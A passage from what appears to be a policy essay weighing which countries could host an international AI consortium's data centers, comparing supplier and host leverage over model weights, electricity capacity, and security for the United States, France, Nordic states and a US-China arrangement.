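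A supplier state can usually deny others an asset more easily than it can obtain it, unless its own company runs the site or has secret access. On June 12, for example, Washington stopped people from using two models but did not take the weights. A host can both block access to the asset and take it. If the United States supplied the chips and Norway hosted the site, Washington could still slow the project, but it would have to persuade or hack someone to get the model.

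### The case for a great power

If the largest supplier can interfere with the machines wherever they are, the partners could reasonably consider hosting them in that supplier's own country, the United States. The country generated 4,430 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026), so a five-gigawatt site would use about 1 percent of its output. It also has the engineers, the chip designers and most of the existing AI data centers, so a project there could start years earlier than one that first had to build up an industry in Norway or Switzerland.

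A great power can also defend the site better and is harder to bully into handing over the weights, a constant danger for a small host. But size and nuclear weapons don't stop every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them against parked bombers, which are smaller targets than a data center. The bombers were at several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

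The best argument for putting machines in the United States is probably that it might not join otherwise. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept less than half of the computing power, and a project without the country would have to compete against it. If allies refused to put machines there, they might keep full control of a model too weak to matter. By agreeing, they would at least get a vote, some inspection rights, and knowledge of what the leading project was doing.

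The safeguards are weakest against a host that also supplies the chips, because it has plenty of other chips and the least to fear from sanctions. Placing the site there also gives one country the powers of both host and supplier. Partners who accept such a host should require early chip deliveries to the other sites as a condition of joining.

France is an intermediate option that the existing plans hardly discuss. It produced 544 TWh in 2025 and used about 449, according to the *2025 Annual Electricity Review* from RTE, the French grid operator. The surplus of 95 TWh would run two five-gigawatt sites. France has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO and the EU. It depends on foreign chips, which would limit what it could do with a seized cluster. In the Eurodif dispute, France withheld one partner's share but kept the other partners.

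The best host depends on who the members are. For a group of American allies, neutrality has little value. Norway or Sweden would be better than Switzerland because they have more electricity, a defense guarantee and fewer problems with chip licenses, and France could host the largest site. A group of middle powers that wanted to be independent of both Washington and Beijing could use the same hosts, but it would first need a chip supply that Washington couldn't stop, and none exists at this scale.

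None of the five candidates would be a good host for a consortium that includes both the United States and China. China would object to a NATO country and could no longer count on Switzerland or Austria to stay out of Western sanctions. Singapore would be acceptable to both members but doesn't have enough electricity. The UAE does, but it is within range of Iranian drones. Such a consortium might do better with two matched clusters, one in the United States and one in China, and a neutral office for the inspectors. Each rival would then host half of the machines and have a reason not to interfere with the other half.
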